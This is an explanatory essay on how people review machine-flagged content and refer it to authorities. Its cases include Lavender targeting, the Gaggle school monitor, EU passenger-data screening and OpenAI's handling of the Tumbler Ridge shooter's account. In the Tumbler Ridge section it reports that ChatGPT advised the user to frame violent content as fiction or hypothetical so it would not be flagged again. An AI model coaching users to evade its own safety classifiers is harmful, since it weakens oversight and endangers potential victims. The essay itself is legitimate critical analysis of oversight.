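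Israel's military, the IDF, disputes the account. In its response to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to UPI (2024), an army spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

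The army and the officers contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. They disagree less directly about the review, because the army cites what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The directives could have required an independent examination that took officers 20 seconds.

Outside assessments have mostly been critical. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and rough approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found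 Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

### Monitoring what pupils write

US schools also rely on quick readings of machine-flagged material, though the result is more often a talk with a counsellor than an arrest. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle monitors, day and night, what about six million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts write on school accounts and devices. Its software looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying and violence and sends screenshots to reviewers. If they think the matter may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. In an emergency it telephones the school, and if nobody answers it may ask the police to check on the pupil.

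Keierleber interviewed eight former Gaggle moderators. Up to 600 contractors at a time did the first reading and passed worrying items to a smaller team of employees. They were under pressure to review 300 incidents an hour, or one every 12 seconds. A Gaggle advert reproduced by Durst (2023) in *EXTRA CASH* asked for "at least 275 items per hour" and a high level of accuracy. Former contractors said their training consisted of a slideshow and an online quiz. One admitted to clicking through items half-heartedly.

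Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that some people don't make decisions quickly and may not be right for the job. A spokeswoman said the first reading needed little training because contractors passed on anything doubtful. This design is sensible if most of the material is obviously harmless. One former contractor, Conor Scott, said that "99% of the time" the software had flagged things like pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War, which a reader can dismiss quickly. But under this rule, contractors in a hurry would probably confirm too much and leave the employees to sort it out.

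The best figures on the outcome come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained records of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had reported to the school district in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework (Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). In one photography class, staff called pupils to the principal's office over suspected nudity, and the pupils used their own copies of the photos to show the software was wrong. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

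A precision of about one-third is poor if each alert brings the police, but it suggests that the reviewers removed many harmless items. If Scott's 99% was typical and reviewers confirmed 95% of the real problems, a precision of one-third would mean they wrongly confirmed only about 2% of the harmless items. That would be much better than the 10% assumed for careful reviewers in the example. The comparison is rough because it combines one contractor's recollection with figures from a single district in a different period. It also leaves out pupils in danger whose messages the software or a contractor missed.

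Gaggle's results may not apply to its competitors. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils. Ten reported using AI to flag activity, but only six reported having a team of people to review the flags. If a company has no such team, a teacher or principal may be the first person to read an alert.

By the time Gaggle's alerts reach a school, there may be few enough for staff to look into them properly. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle alerts concerned nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of enrolment, but one counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that only three or four arrived each month. The district contacted parents immediately in about half of the cases. A counsellor who gets one alert a week can talk to the pupil, which Gaggle's reviewers cannot do.

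Laws and school rules can still force a quick response. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

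Anyone who read the earlier messages could have seen that the joke was a reply to teasing. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a careful reader might have felt obliged to report it anyway. Patterson said the school had not used Gaggle as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

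Alerts about suicide can also lead to children being hospitalised against their will. In Polk County, Florida, officers said the school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalisations may have saved a child's life. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and say they did not help.

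Schools and vendors have a strong argument for accepting many false alarms. If a missed suicide note can lead to a death and a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation, the threshold for flagging a message should be low. Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,400 pupils' lives in one school year. Susan Enfield, then superintendent of a district near Seattle, said the company had found a suicide note early one morning, in time for staff to respond. Officials in Lawrence said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Vancouver pays about $328,000 for three years of the service, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor.

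Those reports don't show how many of the pupils would have got help anyway. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence, and they cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author, pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to act on them.

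Some communities have objected to the monitoring itself. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. In Lawrence, nine current and former pupils sued the district in 2025, alleging that the surveillance violated their privacy and press freedom. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar service, ManagedMethods, and a jury trial is due in January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026).

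A case in Arizona suggests that more time and context are not always enough. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, describes a pupil at Marana High School who was drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school unless he got a better grade, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. He never sent or saved it, but the school's monitoring software captured it, and the principal called his mother within an hour. She explained that it was a joke, and her son had a clean disciplinary record. The school suspended him anyway, and the family's lawsuit is before a state trial court.

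## When a human confirmation counts as a decision

Clicking "confirm" leaves the same record whether or not the reviewer studied the case. The click counts as a decision only if the reviewer could have refused, and would have done so had the evidence pointed the other way. Otherwise, the software's alert in effect determined the outcome.

A *meaningful confirmation* is one that a reviewer makes with:

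1. enough time to examine the alert
2. information beyond the score that could show the flag to be wrong
3. authority to refuse
4. no penalty for refusing.

A reviewer who has all four can still make a mistake. But if any is missing, the confirmation is weak evidence about the message, even when it looks sound.

**Time.** An experienced reviewer takes four seconds to confirm the flag on the message "I'm outside her flat with the knife". That is long enough to understand the message, so her confirmation may well be a decision. But if the screen moves on after 12 seconds whatever she does, she has no chance to check whether the writer was quoting a play.

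In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states the time condition for a whole organisation: the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 80 hours, but 1,000 alerts that need five minutes each take 83, so some alerts will get less time than they need, however conscientious the staff are. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays flat, doubling the capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical and designed for places like patent offices and scientific journals, but a queue of flagged messages can grow in the same way.

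**Information.** Another reviewer has a full hour, but sees only a score of 0.95 and a summary by the same model: "The user describes plans to attack a colleague." If the model misread the conversation, the summary will contain the same mistake, even though it looks like additional evidence. The reviewer needs to read the conversation to find the mistake, no matter how long they study the summary.

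**Authority.** A school employee recognises a flagged message as a joke but forwards it to the police because school rules require staff to forward every flag that mentions a weapon. The rule may be sensible, but whoever wrote it made the decision. The record should therefore show that the employee forwarded the flag under the rule. If the flag is marked "confirmed", the police will assume that someone judged the threat to be real.

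A reviewer may dismiss any alert, but her manager checks only dismissals and has disciplined a colleague for missing a threat. She confirms a doubtful message because nobody will question a confirmation. An organisation is entitled to hold staff responsible for carelessness, but it has to apply the same standard to confirmations and dismissals, or it gives reviewers a reason to confirm messages they doubt.

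### A written reason for "no"

Having to fill in a text box can be enough to penalise officials for disagreeing with a tool. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about it. Its paper *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

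The group complained to the UK's data protection regulator in August 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the group accused the Home Office of using "design nudges" that encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, quotes the Home Office's account of the tool. The Home Office says that IPIC applies business rules and only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one and can accept or reject it, and that there are no targets for either. It adds that the tool is not trained and does no profiling. This is a good answer to the suspicion of a quota, but it does not explain why rejecting a recommendation should take more work than accepting one. Privacy International's account shows that officials have an incentive to agree with the tool, but it gives no acceptance rates, so it does not show how often they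 agree for that reason.

IPIC does not screen messages for threats, but the same design would take up much of reviewers' time if it were applied to flagged messages. In the earlier example, ten reviewers shared 1,000 alerts a day, and each confirmed about 11 and dismissed about 89. If every dismissal needed a written reason that took two minutes, each reviewer would spend almost three hours a day writing them. Requiring reasons only for confirmations would reduce that to 22 minutes. A reviewer who is behind schedule could save time by confirming doubtful messages under the first rule or dismissing them under the second.

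Asking staff why they rejected a recommendation can show developers what the tool gets wrong and reveal careless dismissals of real threats. But in the randomised experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra work, so requiring reasons only for rejections would probably do harm. An organisation could instead ask for a short reason whether staff accept or reject a recommendation, or ask for reasons in a random sample of each.

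### Europe's rules on air passengers

Air passenger data in the EU go through the same stages of flagging, review and referral as messages do. Under EU law, airlines send booking data, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each country. The unit's software compares them with police databases and with patterns that may indicate crime, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose. Staff then review the matches and pass some of them on to the police or other authorities.

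In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive behind this system, subject to strict limits. Staff must review every match individually and by non-automated means. Governments must give them clear rules and objective criteria, and the unit must document the review. If the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, the unit may not pass the match on. The authorities that receive a match may not take a decision that seriously affects someone based only on the automated processing. If the reviewer and the software disagree, those authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

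People affected must also be able to understand how the criteria work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) stresses that this includes the criteria for the human review. It also says that a supposed connection between a passenger's data and a serious crime must be based on facts and evidence, not just an officer's subjective expectation.

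The court also limited which software can flag a passenger. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the judges held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. They reasoned that if the software is opaque, it might be impossible to find out why it produced a match. Individual review could then become redundant, and a passenger could be unable to challenge the result effectively.

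A classifier that developers train once and then leave unchanged does not clearly fall under this ban, because it doesn't alter its own criteria while in use. But the judges' concern about opacity applies to it just as much, since a reviewer who cannot find out why the software flagged someone does not fully meet the information condition.

The EU-wide figures come from the European Commission (2020). The German figures come from government answers to parliament, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

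| Place and year | Matched by software | Passed on after human review | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 cases | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 41% |

The court said that "at least five out of six" people matched in 2018 and 2019 were matched wrongly. That is right for 2018 and slightly too high for 2019, according to the Commission's percentages. The European Data Protection Board (2021) applied the 2019 rates to the previous year's air traffic and estimated that roughly 5.5 million passengers would be matched in a year, of whom reviewers would clear 4.4 million and pass on one million. It attributed many of the false matches to poor data. For example, bookings do not always include a date of birth,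 so the software can confuse a passenger with someone on a police list who has the same name.

These reviewers appear to have much more time than the moderators who read an alert every 12 or 20 seconds. Germany's unit had 100 filled posts when the government reported the 2025 figures. If half the staff only reviewed matches, 220 days a year, each would handle about 22 cases a day and could spend about 20 minutes on each. The share of staff is a guess, since the unit also answers thousands of search requests from other authorities.

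A confirmed match does not mean that the passenger has done anything wrong. In Germany in 2025, officers acted on matches with wanted people 12,819 times after finding the passenger and confirming their identity. In 1,556 of those cases, the police alert called for an arrest. The unit also passed on 76,204 reports based on alerts for objects, but the government did not evaluate their outcomes.

The German figures also don't measure how well the reviewers handle suspicious patterns, which are more like a text classifier's flags than a name on a list is. Patterns produced only 4,615 of the cases in 2025, and the government did not say how many of those the reviewers confirmed. Checking whether two people share a date of birth is much easier than judging whether an odd route or an angry message points to a crime.

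### When the score is already the decision

A person may formally make a decision but nearly always follow the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a number, and that the bank decided.

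The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the rules on automated decisions would not apply to the agency that had calculated the score if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision.

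The SCHUFA reasoning fits a suspicion list fairly well. If a company's software sends flags to an agency that acts on nearly all of them, the agency's confirmation adds little. But the ruling is about contracts, and the general data protection law does not cover the police when they process data to fight crime. A separate directive has a similar rule for them, but it isn't settled whether courts would extend the reasoning to it.

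The meaning of a high agreement rate also depends on how many of the tool's flags are right. If 95% are right, a reviewer who confirms 95% of them may be doing an excellent job. In the 10-million-message example, where fewer than 1% of flags are right, the same rate would show that the reviewers were no longer deciding for themselves.

European data protection authorities had already addressed token reviewers in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover two of the four conditions, information and authority.

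### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

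Neither article sets a minimum time per case or forbids managers from penalising refusals. A reviewer can be fully aware of automation bias and still have only 12 seconds for each alert. Naito similarly argues that oversight rules of this kind assume that reviewers can examine what they approve, whatever the volume.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, which include several kinds of police work. A company's moderation software is generally not on that list, even if the police receive some of its flags.

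The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that runs a classifier only for national security therefore has no duties under Article 14, while a police force that uses the same software to investigate crime may have them. The exclusion covers some of the systems most likely to put a person on a watchlist.

### Files that nobody at the company has opened

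In the United States, whether the police need a warrant to open a flagged file can depend on whether a company employee looked at it first. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already examined something and hands it over, the police may repeat the examination without a warrant, because they will learn only what the company's search already revealed. They need a warrant to go further than the company did. Lawyers call this the *private search doctrine*.

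The leading cases are about images of child sexual abuse. Companies find known images by comparing *hashes*, short codes that software calculates from files to identify them. In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's software found that four email attachments matched images Google employees had already classified as abuse. Google reported the attachments automatically, and nobody there opened Wilson's files. A police investigator then opened them without a warrant.

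In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled that an investigator's viewing of the files was an unlawful search. Google had known only that the files matched and which category they belonged to, while the investigator saw what they showed. A Google employee had once looked at matching images from somewhere else, but the court ruled that this made no difference.

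The Second Circuit, which includes New York, reached the same conclusion about the search in *United States v. Maher* in 2024, but it upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith on the law as they understood it. Two other appeals courts had sided with the police, the Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* (2020). They reasoned that a hash match is so reliable that opening the file merely confirms what the company already knew.

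That argument is much weaker for a text classifier. A hash match identifies a particular file that somebody has seen before, whereas a classifier estimates what kind of message a new text is. If 99% of its flags are wrong, an officer who opens a flagged message learns a great deal that the company's software could not determine. Under the reasoning in *Wilson*, the police would then need a warrant or another legal basis to open the message, unless an employee had read it first.

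This gives companies and police a practical reason to have an employee look at flagged messages, but the employee does not have to review them well. An employee who opens a message for three seconds and forwards it has viewed it, so the police can probably view it too, even if none of the four conditions is met. The doctrine protects the account holder's privacy and was not designed to test whether the employee judged the threat correctly.

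Whether a person has viewed the flagged message also matters less for opening an investigation than for opening a file. In *Full Statement of Miranda Bogen* (2024), Bogen told a US government privacy board that the FBI can begin a preliminary investigation on "any allegation or information" indicating a possible crime or threat to national security. Bogen thinks this standard is so low that an AI recommendation alone might meet it.

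### Green's case against relying on oversight

All these rules assume that a human reviewer makes a flawed tool safer. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. His argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Governments respond to worries about a flawed tool by requiring a person to oversee it.
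2. People cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, and they often override the tool when it is right.
3. A safeguard that doesn't work cannot justify using a tool that would be unacceptable without it.
4. Officials and the public nevertheless treat the safeguard as a justification, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the overseer instead of the people who chose the tool.

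Green concludes that oversight rules can legitimise tools that governments should not be using. He wants agencies to show that a tool is appropriate, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they use the tool. He thinks the public should then have a say in whether to approve it.

The passenger-data ruling supports the first premise and part of the fourth. The judges knew that most automated matches were wrong, and they held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows. Review was therefore one of the main reasons the system could continue despite so many false matches. But the judges required more than a signature, and specified what reviewers had to check and when they had to refuse.

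The second premise is the most open to challenge. Reviewers across the EU discarded more than four in five matches, and the child-abuse call screeners described earlier noticed many wrong scores. Defenders of oversight can reply that imperfect review still removes many errors and makes an identifiable person responsible for each case. Someone wrongly listed can ask that person for reasons, which is impossible with a score.

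The reply is strong if the tool is going to be used anyway. In the earlier example, careful reviewers remove about 9,000 of a day's 10,000 false alerts. But 1,000 innocent people remain under suspicion, along with the writers of 85 real threats, and without the tool no one would have noticed most of those 1,000. Defenders compare the reviewed tool with the same tool unreviewed, while Green also compares it with having no tool. To answer him, an agency would have to argue that finding the 85 threats is worth suspecting the 1,000 people, and it could not show that from the quality of the review alone.

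Whether a reviewer is responsible for a wrong confirmation depends on the four conditions. Bogen warns against making the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", a person who is accountable for a system's behaviour without the training or opportunity to control it. A reviewer who had the original conversation, enough time and a free choice can fairly be asked to explain a wrong confirmation. If she had 12 seconds and a rule against dismissing anything that mentioned a weapon, the manager who set the pace and wrote the rule should explain it instead.

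## Referral: when a flag leaves the organisation that raised it

In a *referral*, one organisation passes a confirmed flag to another that can investigate it. This makes the flag much more serious, because a company can only close an account, while the police can search a house or arrest someone. It also takes the case away from the people who know how weak the evidence is. A police officer who receives a case from a company usually can't tell whether the reviewer spent 12 seconds on the conversation or an hour.

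| What the sender may know | What the receiver may get | The mistake that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| How often similar flags turn out to be wrong | A category, such as "threat to life" | Treating a small chance as near-certainty |
| The whole conversation, including signs of a joke or a story | The most alarming passages | Reading fiction as a plan |
| That two reviewers disagreed | The company's final decision | Assuming that nobody had doubts |
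| That several people use the account | The name of the account holder | Suspecting the wrong member of a household |

Some of this loss is justified. A company that sent the police two years of someone's private conversations to report one threat would expose far more than it needed to, and an urgent warning has to be short. But neither reason justifies leaving out the reviewers' doubts, because a sentence about them adds little length and omitting it protects nobody's privacy.

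### From "possible" to "known for"

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him describe how an office worker poisons his boss. The record of this conversation could change as follows:

1. The company's reviewer writes: "Possible threat to employer. User calls it a short story, but the office seems to be his own."
2. The referral gives the man's name, the category "threat to life" and the three worst passages.
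3. The police log reads: "Reported by AI company for threatening to kill his employer."
4. A year later, an officer who stops the man for speeding reads: "Known for threats to kill."

Nobody has to lie for a flag on a man's short story to become a claim about the man. "Possible" describes the state of the evidence. "Reported by" describes an event, so it remains true even if he turns out to be a novelist. "Known for" describes the man himself, and the officer at the roadside has no way of finding out that the flagged text was fiction.

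A report can also seem better supported after one agency passes it to another. An officer who finds the same accusation in two agencies' files may count it as two pieces of evidence, even if the second agency only forwarded the company's report. In an earlier example, about 14% of the cases that reviewers confirmed were real threats. Forwarding the report should leave that chance at 14%. An independent witness's account would raise it to about 62% if such an account were ten times as likely for a real threat as for a harmless message.

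### The 2025 student visa cases

A US trial revealed a chain of government referrals. In March 2025 immigration officers began arresting foreign students and academics who had supported the Palestinian cause. The American Association of University Professors sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials, and the case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, went to trial in Boston that July.

Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US immigration enforcement agency, testified that a team of analysts had looked into more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote between 100 and 200 reports, and the agency referred cases to the State Department, which can revoke visas. A referral could therefore include an intelligence report on someone whose name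 came from an activist website.

The official wording about Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, became stronger after her arrest. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to student demands over Gaza. The State Department memo revoking her visa mentioned the article and cited an assessment that her associations "may undermine U.S. foreign policy". After her arrest, a government spokeswoman said investigators had found that she "engaged in activities in support of Hamas". The Washington Post reported that an earlier State Department memo had found no evidence that she had made public statements supporting a terrorist organisation.

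In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their pro-Palestinian speech. The government had denied that any such policy existed.

The trial does not show that AI selected these people. Axios had reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, but Hatch described a route from a website to human analysts. The case is therefore useful evidence about referrals but provides little evidence about the accuracy of text classifiers.

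### How OpenAI decides to tell the police

The company that runs a chatbot's classifier also decides whether to hand over a user's name. OpenAI's staff review flagged conversations and investigate the most serious cases. The company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

A threat can be "credible" without being "imminent", such as a detailed plan for next spring. A drunken outburst about tonight can be the reverse. If staff apply both tests strictly, they will not refer someone who seems dangerous but has not chosen a date.

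US law leaves much of the decision to refer a message to the company. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, explains that the Stored Communications Act allows a company to disclose messages in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. The Act does not require any particular safety measures.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police.

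The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a member of staff at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

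The day after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI met with provincial officials in a meeting arranged before the attack. The company did not mention its earlier concerns, according to The Canadian Press's *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A day later, it asked the province for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force.

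After the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, and gave it to the police. Its system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. Much of what is publicly known about the two accounts comes from Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* magazine, who read large parts of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes his findings, which include fantasies about mass killings and advice from ChatGPT to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that it would not be flagged again.

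OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since written to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the account under its current criteria. These no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

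The classifier had detected the danger and at least some of the reviewers had recognised it, so the main fault may have been in the rule for referrals. In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun to refine that rule "several months" earlier, so the work seems to have started before the attack. But a new rule affects an old case only if someone reads the case again. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see it.

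Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report of violent conversations about guns would have meant more to them than to OpenAI, because they could have connected it with those visits. But the visits themselves had not prevented the attack.

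### The lawsuits and the privacy order

Families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. They accuse the company of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. No court has yet tested their claims about OpenAI's internal decision.

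| Claim | Who makes it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI considered alerting the police in 2025 | OpenAI, quoted by The Wall Street Journal | Confirmed |
| Its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police | The plaintiffs | It did not identify credible and imminent planning |
| The public relations and policy team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them | The plaintiffs in the September lawsuits | It is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and public relations played no part |
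| ChatGPT advised the killer on how to avoid being flagged | Follman | It declined to answer Follman's questions |
| OpenAI's systems flagged the second account before the attack | Nobody; Follman asked whether they had | No answer |

*B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026) reports that British Columbia announced its own lawsuit on 21 September. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Moon, 2026) says the suit is over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities. Earlier that month the province's attorney general, Sharma (2026), had accused the company of failing to report "explicit, flagged threats". This wording is stronger than that of the first press reports, which mentioned "scenarios involving gun violence". A described scenario is not necessarily a threat, though the full conversations might justify Sharma's wording.

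OpenAI argues that Canadian courts should hear the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting because the victims, police officers, mental health providers and much of the evidence are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel witnesses to appear (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

The province's privacy commissioner is investigating separately. The commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the killer's interactions with its products, and the company did not comply. The office opened its investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The office announced on 27 October that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

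The investigation covers how OpenAI used personal information and whether ChatGPT's replies could have influenced behaviour. It may not determine whether the company should have called the police, but the documents could help establish what the reviewers saw and why they dismissed it.

### Referrals since the attack

OpenAI says that the more than 200 referrals it made between July and September 2026 are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or outcome.

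One of them concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son.

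His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators lack context they would need to interpret his messages. For example, "Yes, with the knife" may be an answer to "What does your character do next?" The replies could also strengthen the case against him, for instance if ChatGPT asked whether he was serious and he said yes.

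The example is also of little use for understanding the new figure. If the man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, he was detained around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began, and it cannot be one of the 200.

The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. This may be the same case that Huxiu describes, in which a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them and the company reported him. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the analyst's arrest on 29 May.

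Detectives then compared the conversations with texts he had sent the woman and found a consistent pattern. A referral needs this kind of check, because the texts came from her phone and did not depend on OpenAI's judgement. The man pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking and making written threats, and received eight years' probation. Huxiu also reports that he had no criminal record and did not own a gun, so although the threats were real, we can't conclude from the case that he would have carried them out.

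Anthropic's best-documented referral also comes from Florida. Its software flagged conversations in which a woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. An employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. According to Wilkins, she was charged with making a written threat of violence, a serious felony.

The local sheriff said the arrested woman had admitted using Claude like a "diary". That suggests she wrote the words and did not expect another person to read them, but it doesn't show whether she meant to act on them. People write in diaries about things they would never do, but some attackers have described their plans in diaries beforehand. The arrest shows that the police took the referral seriously, but it can't show that Anthropic was right, because the referral was the reason for the arrest.

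Press reports also give a misleading picture of referrals as a whole, because they cover arrests but usually not visits where officers talk to someone, such as a novelist, and then leave.

### What figures would show accuracy

To judge how accurate its referrals are, OpenAI would have to publish at least:

- how many conversations its software flagged, and how many of those flags reviewers confirmed
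- how many cases went to a deeper investigation, and how many of those to the police
- what the police found in each referred case, including cases they could not resolve
- how many people it had decided not to refer later attacked someone
- what reviewers found when they reread a random sample of dismissed cases.

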